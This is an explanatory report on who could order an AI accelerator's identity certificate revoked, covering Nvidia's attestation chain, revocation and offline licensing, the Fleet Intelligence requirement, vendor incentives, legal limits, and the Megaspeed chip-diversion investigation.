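# Who Can Order an AI Chip's Identity Revoked: Vendors, Export-Control Agencies, Courts and International Bodies

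## What it means to revoke a chip's identity, and who could order it

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), built for training and running AI models. The United States restricts where the most powerful ones may go. Many current accelerators carry a device identity, which consists of a secret key fixed in the individual chip and a certificate that lets others confirm which chip they are dealing with. The vendor, the company that designs and sells the chip, signs the certificate and can revoke it by publishing a statement that the certificate should no longer be trusted.

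Vendors such as Nvidia built these identities so that customers renting a machine could check that the hardware was genuine. The identities could also help enforce export controls. Diversion happens when a legally sold chip moves to a place, user or use that its export terms forbid, and a government or vendor that suspects diversion might want the chip's identity revoked. The power to order this could rest with the vendor alone, an export-control agency, a court or an international body. Nobody appears to have publicly ordered such a revocation for a diverted AI chip, so most of the evidence on how it would work comes from related fields that already revoke identities or cut customers off.

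### How an accelerator gets its identity

Nvidia's scheme is the best documented, partly thanks to outsiders. The company publishes only general descriptions, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by intercepting software calls on a server with eight H100s, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They describe a chain of five certificates:

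1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a device identity key into fuses in the silicon. The key is unique to the chip, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security processor inside the GPU can use it.
2. Nvidia signs a device identity certificate for that key, which vouches that the chip is an authentic Nvidia GPU. A body that signs certificates in this way is a certificate authority.
3. Three more certificates, for the provisioner, the model and the root, sit above the chip's own. They lead up to Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself and which every checker has to take on trust.
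4. When the chip starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for this one too.

Attestation is how a chip proves its identity and software state to someone else. On the H100, a program called a verifier runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine and collects the five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and then checks the signatures. It also queries an Nvidia service to find out whether each certificate has been revoked. If the chain passes, the verifier requests a signed report containing 64 measurement records of the chip's firmware and configuration, and compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

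The status query uses a standard protocol, OCSP, and Nvidia's *API Documentation* gives three possible answers: good, revoked or unknown. The sample answer printed there, from September 2024, carries the signature of a responder whose own certificate names Nvidia Corporation, and its next update falls due a day later. So a revocation could reach the people who check within about a day. (A certificate authority can also publish a list of revoked certificates for others to download, which does the same job less promptly.)

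### What changes after a revocation

Revoking a chip's certificate first changes the result a checker receives. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, that result shows whether the certificate is valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and a separate field gives the reason for a revocation. The checker also gets a warning when the reason is "CERT_HOLD". In the internet's general standard for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift, which would suit a case of suspected diversion because the suspicion could be wrong. Nvidia's page does not explain when the company would use a hold.

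The general standard's list of reasons for revocation includes a stolen key and a withdrawn privilege, but not a chip that went to the wrong country. A diverted chip is normally genuine and its key uncompromised, so revoking its identity uses what people read as a security warning as a penalty. A bank that sees "revoked" on a rented GPU would reasonably assume that an attacker had got into the hardware.

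The verifier checks every certificate in the chain, so revoking one device certificate should make one chip fail verification, while revoking the model certificate should make every chip certified under it fail. An order aimed only at certain buyers' chips therefore needs a reliable record of which serial numbers went to which buyer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of 20 proposed control mechanisms, rates a registry following each chip from fabrication to destruction as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no new science.

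A chip's response to revocation depends on whether its operator has turned on confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data while the GPU is working on it. In that mode, a failed attestation check can block work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Gu and colleagues describe a final step left to the user, who can choose to move the GPU into its ready state once the checks succeed. Nvidia's guide to its attestation software also leaves this step to the user, and notes that it is necessary only when confidential computing is on.

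Whoever runs the machine therefore decides whether a failed check matters. That may be enough when the operator is a cloud provider with a reputation to protect. But a smuggler with a private data centre can leave confidential computing off and keep training models, because nothing in the documented process instructs the chip to stop.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that many rented accelerators give ordinary tenants no access to the vendor's attestation, so even honest users may never notice a revocation. It works around this with a program that recognises a GPU by the pattern of its memory delays. The program needs no vendor key, so a vendor's revocation would not change its result. A revocation may also go unnoticed at sites cut off from the internet. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-premises product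 that stores status data locally for such sites, and a stored "good" status presumably stands until somebody refreshes it.

### Disabling a chip is something else

Disabling a chip means making the chip itself stop or slow down. Policy discussions often confuse this with revoking its identity, but how much harm a mistaken order can do depends on which of the two it requires.

The best-known design for disabling chips is offline licensing, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail. A licence is a signed digital message that unlocks a fixed amount of computing. A meter on the chip tracks how much has been used, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new licence. The chip stores the licence provider's public key in memory that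 nobody can alter, so it can reject forgeries. Each licence names one chip, so operators cannot share it among several, and carries a number that increases with each new licence, so they cannot reuse an old one.

A revocation takes effect only if someone publishes it and someone else checks for it, so the accuser has to act first. A licence lapses unless someone renews it, which leaves the chip's holder to ask for renewal. A licensing authority could therefore cut off a customer by failing to answer, without making any finding against them.

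No accelerator on sale works this way for export control, though Intel has sold processor features under a comparable commercial licence. Ansari judges that remote disablement still requires research and is politically speculative because many states would refuse to let one party control it. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough machines. These ratings are one author's reading of the literature, but they are consistent with the fact that nobody has shown a working prototype of the metering.

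Revoking a chip's identity has little effect today, but it still matters who controls revocation. A licence has to name a particular device, and the location checks that O'Gara and colleagues describe require each chip to sign its replies with its own private key. If licensing or location checks are adopted, whoever keeps the list of trusted identities will control part of the mechanism for disabling chips.

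### Deciding, signing and compelling

The question of who can revoke a chip's identity covers three powers. The first is deciding that a particular chip's identity should be revoked. The second is signing the revocation, which requires the certificate authority's keys. The third is compelling an unwilling signer, by law or by contract.

Other industries put at least some of this separation in writing. CableLabs' *New PKI Certificate Policy* (2024), which governs certificates in the cable-television industry, has separate clauses on when revocation is justified and who may request it. Under a policy like that, the party that signs a revocation can simply be carrying out someone else's request.

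Nvidia holds the signing power for its accelerators, whoever may hold the other two powers. Its root certificate anchors the chain, and its responder signs the answers about certificate status. Intel offers a competing verification service that customers can set up to check Nvidia GPUs locally, but even then the service relies on Nvidia for certificate status. For one network switch tray, Nvidia says that an internal company service manages the root key, headquarters keeps the keys at the next level, and each manufacturing facility has its own signing certificates below that. Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips on the same family of equipment.

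A minister, judge or treaty body that wants an Nvidia GPU's certificate revoked must get Nvidia to do it. A government could publish its own list of suspect serial numbers and order cloud firms to check it, but that separate blacklist would bind only firms within the government's reach, and Nvidia's service would still return the status "good" for the listed chips.

Concentrating revocation power in the vendor is a design choice. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes one of the company's network processors, on which customers can install their own certificate chains in extra slots beside Nvidia's. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, allows one device to have several certificate owners at once. An owner who wanted to revoke a certificate permanently would need a separate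 mechanism, such as a revocation list. A future accelerator could presumably carry a second certificate from a regulator or an international body, which could revoke that certificate without asking the vendor but could not revoke the vendor's.

### The four candidates

The vendor is the obvious first choice to order a revocation because it has the keys, the sales records and often the support relationship. But it also sells the chips, so it loses business if it cuts off a large customer on a rumour and risks trouble with its government if it keeps serving a smuggler. Whichever threat is more immediate biases its judgment.

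In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps the Entity List, which names parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence. Congress has also considered a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks on exported chips. O'Gara and colleagues argue that public bodies are better placed than companies to pursue safety because commercial incentives influence them less. They also worry about regulators who hold too much information and too much power to restrict use. Both points seem right, but a national agency also has an interest that neither covers, because its government may be in a trade dispute with the country where the chips ended up.

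A court offers a hearing before a judge who neither sells chips nor conducts foreign policy, but it is usually slower, and its orders apply only within its jurisdiction. An international body might answer the objection that one country controls revocation, but no existing body has this role. Ansari notes that proposals to require agreement among several independent jurisdictions are still concepts that nobody has designed in detail. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists remote enforcement and multiparty control among its policy options without endorsing them. It recommends substantive and procedural safeguards for any control on computing power, but leaves open who should provide them in a given case.

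### An invented case, and what to ask of the real ones

A made-up example helps to compare the parties that could order a revocation. A vendor sells 2,000 accelerators to a cloud firm in Singapore for $60 million, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The chips attest to the vendor at regular intervals. One month, 600 of them, worth $18 million, stop reporting and are rumoured to be in another country.

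The rumour may be true. The chips may also be in storage, waiting for a building with enough power. The firm may have lawfully resold some of them to a buyer who never set up the reporting. Others may be running offline in data centres that isolate their networks for security. A mixture is quite likely. If 200 of the 600 are in a warehouse, revoking the whole batch strips the identity from $6 million of hardware that nobody has diverted. Reports from the other 1,400 chips aren't conclusive either. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracted a chip's private key could load it onto another chip and answer from there.

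Five questions apply to this example and to every real case:

1. *Who decides?* A sales compliance team, an agency official and a judge would all be looking at the same 600 silent chips, and each would have different records to hand.
2. *On what evidence?* An evidentiary standard fixes how strong the proof must be before a decision-maker may act. O'Gara and colleagues mention a severe one for location checks: if the measurements cannot rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume the chip is there. Applied to silence, that rule would condemn all 600. The same authors list false positives, and the disruption they cause to legitimate users, among the unsolved problems.
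3. *With what stake?* The vendor hopes for the Singapore firm's next order. An agency that misses a diversion will have to explain itself to legislators.
4. *Who can review the decision?* If the chips are in a warehouse, the owner needs somebody independent to show them to, and a way to get the certificates restored. A hold would make that easier than a permanent revocation.
5. *Whose law applies?* The vendor may be American, the buyer is in Singapore, and the chips may be in a third country whose government regards them as lawfully bought. Some countries have blocking laws, which forbid or penalise compliance with certain foreign sanctions or controls, so a firm that obeys the order in one place could break the law in another.

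## Nvidia deciding alone

Nvidia holds the signing keys, so it can revoke a GPU's certificate without an order from anyone. In the invented case of the 600 silent chips, it could act on the rumour alone, and the Singapore firm might find out only when its customers' checks began to fail.

### What Nvidia can withdraw

Nvidia could in principle make a chip fail attestation without marking its device certificate as revoked or publishing any accusation. Its status service could return "unknown" instead of "good", and Nvidia classes a certificate of unknown status as invalid.

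Nvidia also uses separate certificates to sign the reference values that a verifier compares with a GPU's driver and firmware. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a user whose driver fails because of a revoked certificate must switch to an unrevoked version. Revoking one of these certificates would affect every GPU running that driver, so it is a poor way to target a single smuggler.

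Nvidia also has leverage through its contracts. Anyone who offers its attestation software as part of a paid service needs a commercial licence from Nvidia, and the on-premises version for isolated sites also requires an agreement. A cloud firm that lost those agreements would struggle to sell verified computing even if the status service still returned "good" for all its GPUs. Nvidia can also refuse a customer's next order, which probably worries most customers more than anything that could happen to a certificate.

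The guides to GPU attestation don't list Nvidia's grounds for revoking a device certificate. Formal grounds would belong in the certificate policies, which Nvidia keeps in a separate section of its device-identity site. The site also has a page for reporting a compromise, such as a stolen key.

Nvidia's advice to users also assumes that certificates are revoked because of security problems. The troubleshooting guide recommends that anyone whose GPU fails because of a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If Nvidia revoked a diverted chip's certificate, the same advice would lead an innocent tenant to look for another supplier.

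A failed check is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. According to an Nvidia advisory, the company's own repair process can make its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, fail the check. During diagnostics, the process permanently switches off faulty memory channels by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU keeps working normally, but drivers older than a certain version do not recognise the change and report a mismatch. An outside agency that saw only the failed checks might have suspected tampering, while Nvidia knew the cause because it had made the repair. This is the best argument for involving the vendor in any decision about a chip's identity, whoever makes the decision.

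### The promise of no kill switches

Some pundits and policymakers had suggested putting kill switches in exported chips to reduce the risk of misuse. Nvidia publicly rejected the idea in August 2025, soon after Chinese regulators questioned it about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such features would give hackers a way in and that no secret backdoor is good.

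This argument is strong against a hidden stop command but weaker against the offline licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe, because designers could publish that mechanism and let outsiders test it. Even a published mechanism would depend on a signing key worth stealing, so Nvidia's worry doesn't disappear.

Taken literally, the promise does not cover revocation, because a revoked chip keeps running. The security argument still partly applies, since an intruder who controlled the service's signing key could report all of a cloud provider's GPUs as revoked. Any customer whose software enforced the check would then stop sending data to those GPUs. Nvidia already accepts a version of this risk because customers need some way to learn about real compromises.

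The harder problem for Nvidia would be explaining to buyers how revocation differs from a kill switch. A foreign cloud firm that had heard "no kill switches" would not be much reassured that its chips still worked if its banking customers' software now rejected them. The August statement therefore means that revocation for diversion would hurt Nvidia commercially, even though the statement does not rule it out.

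### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

On 30 November 2026, a day before members of Congress were due to question chief executive Jensen Huang, Nvidia issued a release titled *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Under a new requirement in the release, neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) based outside the United States must run Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025. The stated purpose, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

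Fleet Intelligence uses a small program, called an agent, that runs on the customer's server. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, the agent streams readings to a service that Nvidia hosts, including each GPU's usage, power draw, temperature and memory errors. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so operators can see what it collects. Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured.

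Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), so it gives Nvidia no means of stopping a GPU. The same article reports that the tool works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that cryptographic attestation is available only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If so, Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100, which is a Hopper chip, but can't prove that the readings come from that particular chip. Many of the older chips that could be in the wrong place would then have weaker evidence of identity than the new ones.

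The figure of 100,000 GPUs is also less informative than it looks, because it counts machines that customers enrolled before Nvidia announced the requirement, presumably mostly because they wanted the monitoring. Anyone planning to move chips to a forbidden country would have been the least likely to enrol. Making the tool compulsory deals with that bias among foreign neoclouds, but the announced rule does not mention American neoclouds or companies that run GPUs in private data centres.

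Accounts differ on who checks identities and locations during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia does, whereas the wording that Business Standard quotes gives the job to customers. If customers do it, they produce the evidence for their own audit, although the readings pass through Nvidia's servers. If Nvidia does it, the company becomes a kind of private inspector for the US government, and foreign customers may be less willing to install the agent.

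TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia has not announced a start date or a method for confirming location. The method matters because the agent runs on a machine the customer controls. An operator could try to deceive Nvidia by routing the agent's traffic through a server in the approved country, and a check that relied only on the network address would miss it.

Nvidia also has not said what happens to a neocloud that refuses. TechRadar found no enforcement procedure or penalty in the announcement. Refusal could lead to a warning, a site visit, a halt to new sales, a report to BIS or a revocation. Some of these would hurt a firm much more than others, even if it had an innocent reason for refusing, such as a privacy law or a contract with its customers.

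Nvidia's most likely sanction against customers who refuse its Fleet Intelligence tool is withholding supply, judging by how one of its partners reacted. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, the head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He said his company would promise to install the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. Firms that need more chips will probably agree to run the tool, but those that already have all they want have much less to lose by refusing.

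### Why Nvidia might revoke too little

Nvidia might hesitate to revoke certificates, most obviously because it could lose sales. Its treatment of Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian cloud company that came under suspicion while buying Nvidia's chips, is the natural case to examine. Revoking a batch of certificates would also amount to admitting that Nvidia had sold chips to the wrong people. Lawmakers would then ask who had approved the sale, so Nvidia might prefer to handle a problem quietly or keep describing it as unproven.

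Nvidia's financial ties to the industry deepen the conflict. *Nvidia forms board committee to oversee national security, export controls*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites estimates that the company has more than half a trillion dollars of commitments in supply and capacity guarantees, data-centre leases and equity investments. The report gives no figure for how much of this involves customers at risk of diversion. But where Nvidia has invested in a cloud firm or guaranteed its capacity, revoking that firm's certificates would reduce the value of Nvidia's assets as well as its sales.

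A simple calculation shows how these interests can change the evidentiary standard without anyone intending it. Let *p* be the probability that the chips really were diverted, *d* the probability that the government later finds out, *L* Nvidia's loss if it does, and *M* the profit that Nvidia gives up by cutting the customer off. A company that looked only at its own accounts would act when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *M*, or in other words when:

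*p* > *M* / (*d* × *L*)

Suppose the Singapore firm's next order would earn Nvidia $60 million in profit, and a proven diversion would cost Nvidia $400 million in fines and lost business. If there is a 20% chance that the government finds out, Nvidia acts only when it is more than 75% sure that the chips were diverted. If a congressional inquiry raises that chance to 60%, the threshold falls to 25%, even though the evidence about the 600 chips is the same.

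A neutral decision-maker would weigh the harm that diverted chips could do against the harm of wrongly accusing their owner. Nvidia has a financial incentive to consider these harms only to the extent that the government can fine it or the owner can sue it.

### Why it might revoke too much

The same formula applies when *M* is negative, meaning that Nvidia gains from a revocation even if the probability of diversion is zero.

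The resale market is the clearest example. Suppose a company buys 600 used GPUs for $15,000 each instead of new ones at $30,000. If Nvidia revokes the used GPUs' certificates and the buyer needs verified hardware, the buyer has to replace the chips, and Nvidia may collect $18 million for new ones. Nvidia could justify the revocation by saying it had lost track of the chips when they changed hands, though manufacturers lose track of most second-hand goods.

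Nvidia could also be tempted to use revocation in disputes with customers. A reseller that owes money or complains about faulty equipment would have a weaker bargaining position if Nvidia could make its stock fail verification, and so would a cloud firm that had started buying AMD's accelerators. Fleet Intelligence adds to this worry because its readings would show Nvidia how heavily a customer uses its GPUs, which is valuable information about a firm that may compete with cloud companies in which Nvidia has invested.

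No evidence has emerged that Nvidia has revoked a certificate for any of these reasons, but it already uses its commercial position to influence how customers run their businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia warned neoclouds to keep their Chinese clients to 49% and told them that new US rules could expose them to lawsuits. That may have been sound legal advice, but a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment would find it hard to treat it as optional.

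### Whether the pressures balance

One could reply that Nvidia has strong reasons to get these decisions right, starting with legal exposure. US export regulations forbid selling or servicing a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred, and regulators can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. Civil penalties can reach twice the transaction's value, which would be $120 million for the hypothetical $60 million sale.

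Under this rule, ignorance protects Nvidia less than it might seem to, and Fleet Intelligence weakens that protection further. Before the tool existed, Nvidia could say that it had no idea where a customer's chips were. Now, when 600 enrolled chips stop reporting to its servers, Nvidia has a record of it and has to decide what to do. By requiring the tool, Nvidia has increased its own exposure. That is a reason to take the announcement seriously, and it does more than any statement of principle would to reduce the risk of Nvidia revoking too little.

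The law does much less to stop Nvidia from revoking too many chips' identities. An export agency can punish Nvidia for supplying a smuggler, but it has no particular reason to punish the company for treating a reseller in Kuala Lumpur unfairly. The reseller would have to bring its own claim, probably against the supplier its business depends on.

Concern for its reputation gives Nvidia a similar bias, because investors can see a smuggling scandal but are unlikely ever to hear about a small cloud firm that lost its certificates by mistake. Tom's Hardware reports that S&P Global Ratings put Nvidia on notice for a possible downgrade, citing uncertainty about who would succeed its leadership, stricter export controls and allegations of diversion. S&P expected to lower the rating by only one notch, but warned that the damage could grow if investigations harmed Nvidia's reputation or prospects.

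Nvidia also created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on 17 November 2026, with three directors as members and Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair. The Straits Times reports that the committee will work with independent legal and trade experts and meet at least quarterly, sometimes without management. Nvidia's national-security and trade-compliance teams report to the committee but answer to the chief executive for day-to-day operations.

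A committee like this can set rules, ask why the company ignored a warning and protect an employee who raised one. It is less suited to individual cases, because a wrongly accused owner could not wait three months for the next meeting.

The officers who would handle individual cases are closer to management. Under the November announcement, a new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. The chief security officer will report directly to the chief executive, as will a new vice president whose team will assess the national-security risk of products, services and customers. The person best placed to warn that a major customer looks like a smuggler will therefore report to the executive with overall responsibility for sales.

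Direct access to the chief executive often gives officers like these authority and makes them harder to ignore than security staff several levels down. But the board has also set up an independent committee to investigate allegations involving Huang himself, Business Standard reports. He has supported the inquiry and promised to cooperate. Whatever it finds, an officer who disagreed with him about a customer would need a protected way to reach the board, and only the compliance officer has a stated one. The duties announced for the three posts cover compliance, security and risk assessment, but not deciding when to revoke a certificate or hearing an owner's appeal.

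### Acting against hardware it has sold

Even a fair decision might be unlawful, because Nvidia no longer owns the chips it has sold. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a dispute about refilled printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, whatever restrictions it attaches to the sale. The seller can still enforce those restrictions under contract law, but generally only against someone who agreed to them. A company that bought 200 of the Singapore firm's 2,000 chips second-hand may have no agreement with Nvidia, even if the Singapore firm promised Nvidia not to re-export them.

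Computer-misuse law is a more serious obstacle to disabling chips. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending it a command. The act counts making a system unavailable as damage, and it covers computers abroad if their use affects US commerce. It gives manufacturers no general right to damage machines they have sold. A remote command that stopped a customer's GPUs could therefore be an offence unless the customer had agreed to it or another law authorised it. Singapore has its own Computer Misuse Act, so the buyer in the example could also complain to the authorities there.

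The best-known dispute over remote disabling is *Revlon v. Logisticon*. In 1990 the cosmetics company Revlon was unhappy with inventory software from Logisticon, a California supplier, and withheld a payment. That October, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. Two of Revlon's main distribution centres stopped work for about three days, which Revlon claimed held up some $20 million of deliveries. Logisticon said it was repossessing its own product. Revlon sued, but the two sides settled, so no court ruled on who was right.

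A federal court in Minnesota did rule on a similar dispute a year later, in *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* A supplier had remotely deactivated the software of farm equipment dealers who stopped paying. The court sided with the supplier because the agreement allowed the supplier to cancel the licence for non-payment. The two cases suggest that a vendor's position depends heavily on what the customer signed.

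These cases are only partly comparable to disabling a GPU. Both suppliers had licensed software and kept ownership of it, whereas a GPU's buyer owns the chip. They also acted over unpaid bills, which they could verify from their own accounts. To establish that a chip had been diverted, Nvidia would need to know what happened inside someone else's building, possibly after two or three resales.

Revoking a chip's certificate is legally safer for Nvidia than disabling the chip, because Nvidia sends nothing to the owner's machine. An owner could still sue for breach of contract if Nvidia had promised working attestation. The owner might also claim trade libel, which is knowingly or recklessly publishing a false statement that disparages someone's goods. Nvidia's advice to stop using devices with revoked certificates would help that claim, because the owner could argue that Nvidia had falsely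 declared sound hardware unsafe. Nvidia would answer that "revoked" means only that it no longer vouches for the chip, a stronger defense if its published grounds for revocation included diversion.

Better contracts could solve much of the problem for future sales. A buyer could agree to run Fleet Intelligence, explain any gap in reporting within a fixed period, and accept a temporary hold if it gave no explanation. The contract could require Nvidia to lift the hold once an independent inspector had seen the chips, and require the buyer to impose the same terms on anyone who later bought the chips. Existing customers might sign such terms in exchange for their next shipment. Nvidia would have much less leverage over an owner who needs no more chips and never checks a certificate.

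## The Megaspeed case: a paying customer under suspicion

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, is the closest real counterpart to the invented firm with 600 silent chips. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. US officials suspected some of the chips were going to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by early December 2026.

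Nvidia and the US government each had to decide on incomplete evidence whether to cut off a large customer, and they made their decisions 17 months apart.

### The government asks questions and Nvidia stops selling

Most of the official chronology comes from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for semiconductor diversion detected suspicious activity. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the departments did not identify the chips or the regulations at issue.

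Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that he had learned of investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Commerce could have asked for Nvidia's records that year or moved to blacklist Megaspeed. Nvidia could have paused sales to Megaspeed while it found out more.

Megaspeed kept buying. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales*, a news digest, describes a surge in sales to the company during the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the United States was due to start requiring licences for AI chip sales worldwide. The government dropped the plan two days before the deadline. Smugglers and honest buyers alike would have hurried to buy before the deadline, so the surge is weak evidence of smuggling.

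In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The request addressed a gap in the government's evidence, because Nvidia knew far more than the government about where its products had gone. Nvidia also learned from the request that the government was checking these sales, which raised the chance that any diversion would come to light.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises that June and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

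The departments gave no reason for Nvidia's decision, but Jensen Huang gave one when he testified 18 months later. Nvidia's chips usually arrive at a data centre inside finished computers, which can sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Huang said Nvidia had been checking Megaspeed's shipments and "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then stopped the sales.

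By this account, Nvidia acted on a customer's refusal to cooperate. The refusal was a reasonable ground for declining to sell more, but it doesn't establish that any box was empty or that its contents had left the country. Someone had to open the boxes to check, because a GPU without power can't sign an attestation.

### What the no-sell list missed

Nvidia's list was private, and no government notified other suppliers that Nvidia had lost confidence in Megaspeed. Nvidia sells many of its GPUs through companies that build servers.

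Internal Megaspeed records that Reuters obtained include an $804 million order from July 2025, a month after the no-sell decision, for 249 computing modules with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ordered them from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese firm that the United States had blacklisted in 2023. At about $3.2 million each, the modules were probably full racks of 72 GPUs, or nearly 18,000 GPUs in all.

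Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers filled, so the record does not prove that Megaspeed received these chips. But it shows how a customer might get around a vendor's private ban. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying after June 2025. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), he has also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International.

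Nvidia could have closed this route by telling its server makers not to supply Megaspeed or its subsidiaries. In December 2026 it told Reuters that it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company. If the July 2025 order was genuine, Nvidia was still completing that review 17 months later. Commerce could also have added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which would have restricted every supplier of controlled items, including Aivres.

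### Where the $13.3 billion comes from

Megaspeed's deals over 2024 and 2025 totaled $13.3 billion, according to the same Reuters review of 110 internal contract approvals. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the main Reuters story with the headline figure in Singapore dollars, describes the total as the value of contracts for Nvidia hardware. A companion article, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), explains that the total includes deposits, contract amendments, loans and overlapping transactions.

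Adding up the largest entries gives a better idea of the mixture:

| Type of entry | Largest items listed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposits from Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore | Two, both from March 2025 | $3.64 billion |
| Hardware that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres | Six orders | $2.53 billion |
| Data-centre space in Malaysia | Five deals, one of them only proposed | $1.92 billion |
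| Computing capacity for customers | Three agreements | $1.89 billion |
| Deals between Megaspeed's own companies | Cloud services and 200 servers | $0.34 billion |

Only the second row consists of Megaspeed's hardware purchases, and some of the same machines may appear again in another row as machines Megaspeed charged for. For example, Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 GPUs for $547 million, and a separate $445 million agreement covers 2,248 computing modules. These are probably the same servers, first bought and then rented out.

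Bloomberg reached a narrower estimate from trade records, finding that Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. This figure is a more useful guide to how much Nvidia and its server makers stood to lose by cutting Megaspeed off.

The Reuters records don't show hardware reaching China or identify the people who used the computing power. Until recently, Chinese firms could often lawfully rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Apex's agreements were for this kind of rental, so large payments from an Alibaba subsidiary are consistent with a legal business.

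### Seventeen months without a listing

By the end of June 2025, the government had its own monitoring data. It had also carried out an on-site inspection, interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and asked for Nvidia's sales records. Commerce still did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted the company listed for months, but that "Commerce BIS has the pen".

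Part of the delay may have come from trade diplomacy. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held back more than 100 listings, including those of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Commerce listed no new entities between October 2025 and November 2026. But diplomacy does not explain the first few months, because BIS was still adding names in October 2025, four months after Nvidia's own decision, and Megaspeed was not among them.

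Investigators may also have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, though that would be odd, since agents had already visited Megaspeed with the police and interviewed its chief executive.

The most serious allegation is that Nvidia influenced the investigation. RedState, a conservative site that credits the New York Times for this part of the story, reports that Teter contacted Commerce investigators in August 2025 after they had declined a meeting. He told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had led him to believe Nvidia could speak with them. RedState also reports that the Justice Department later asked the Commerce agents to pause their work. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure.

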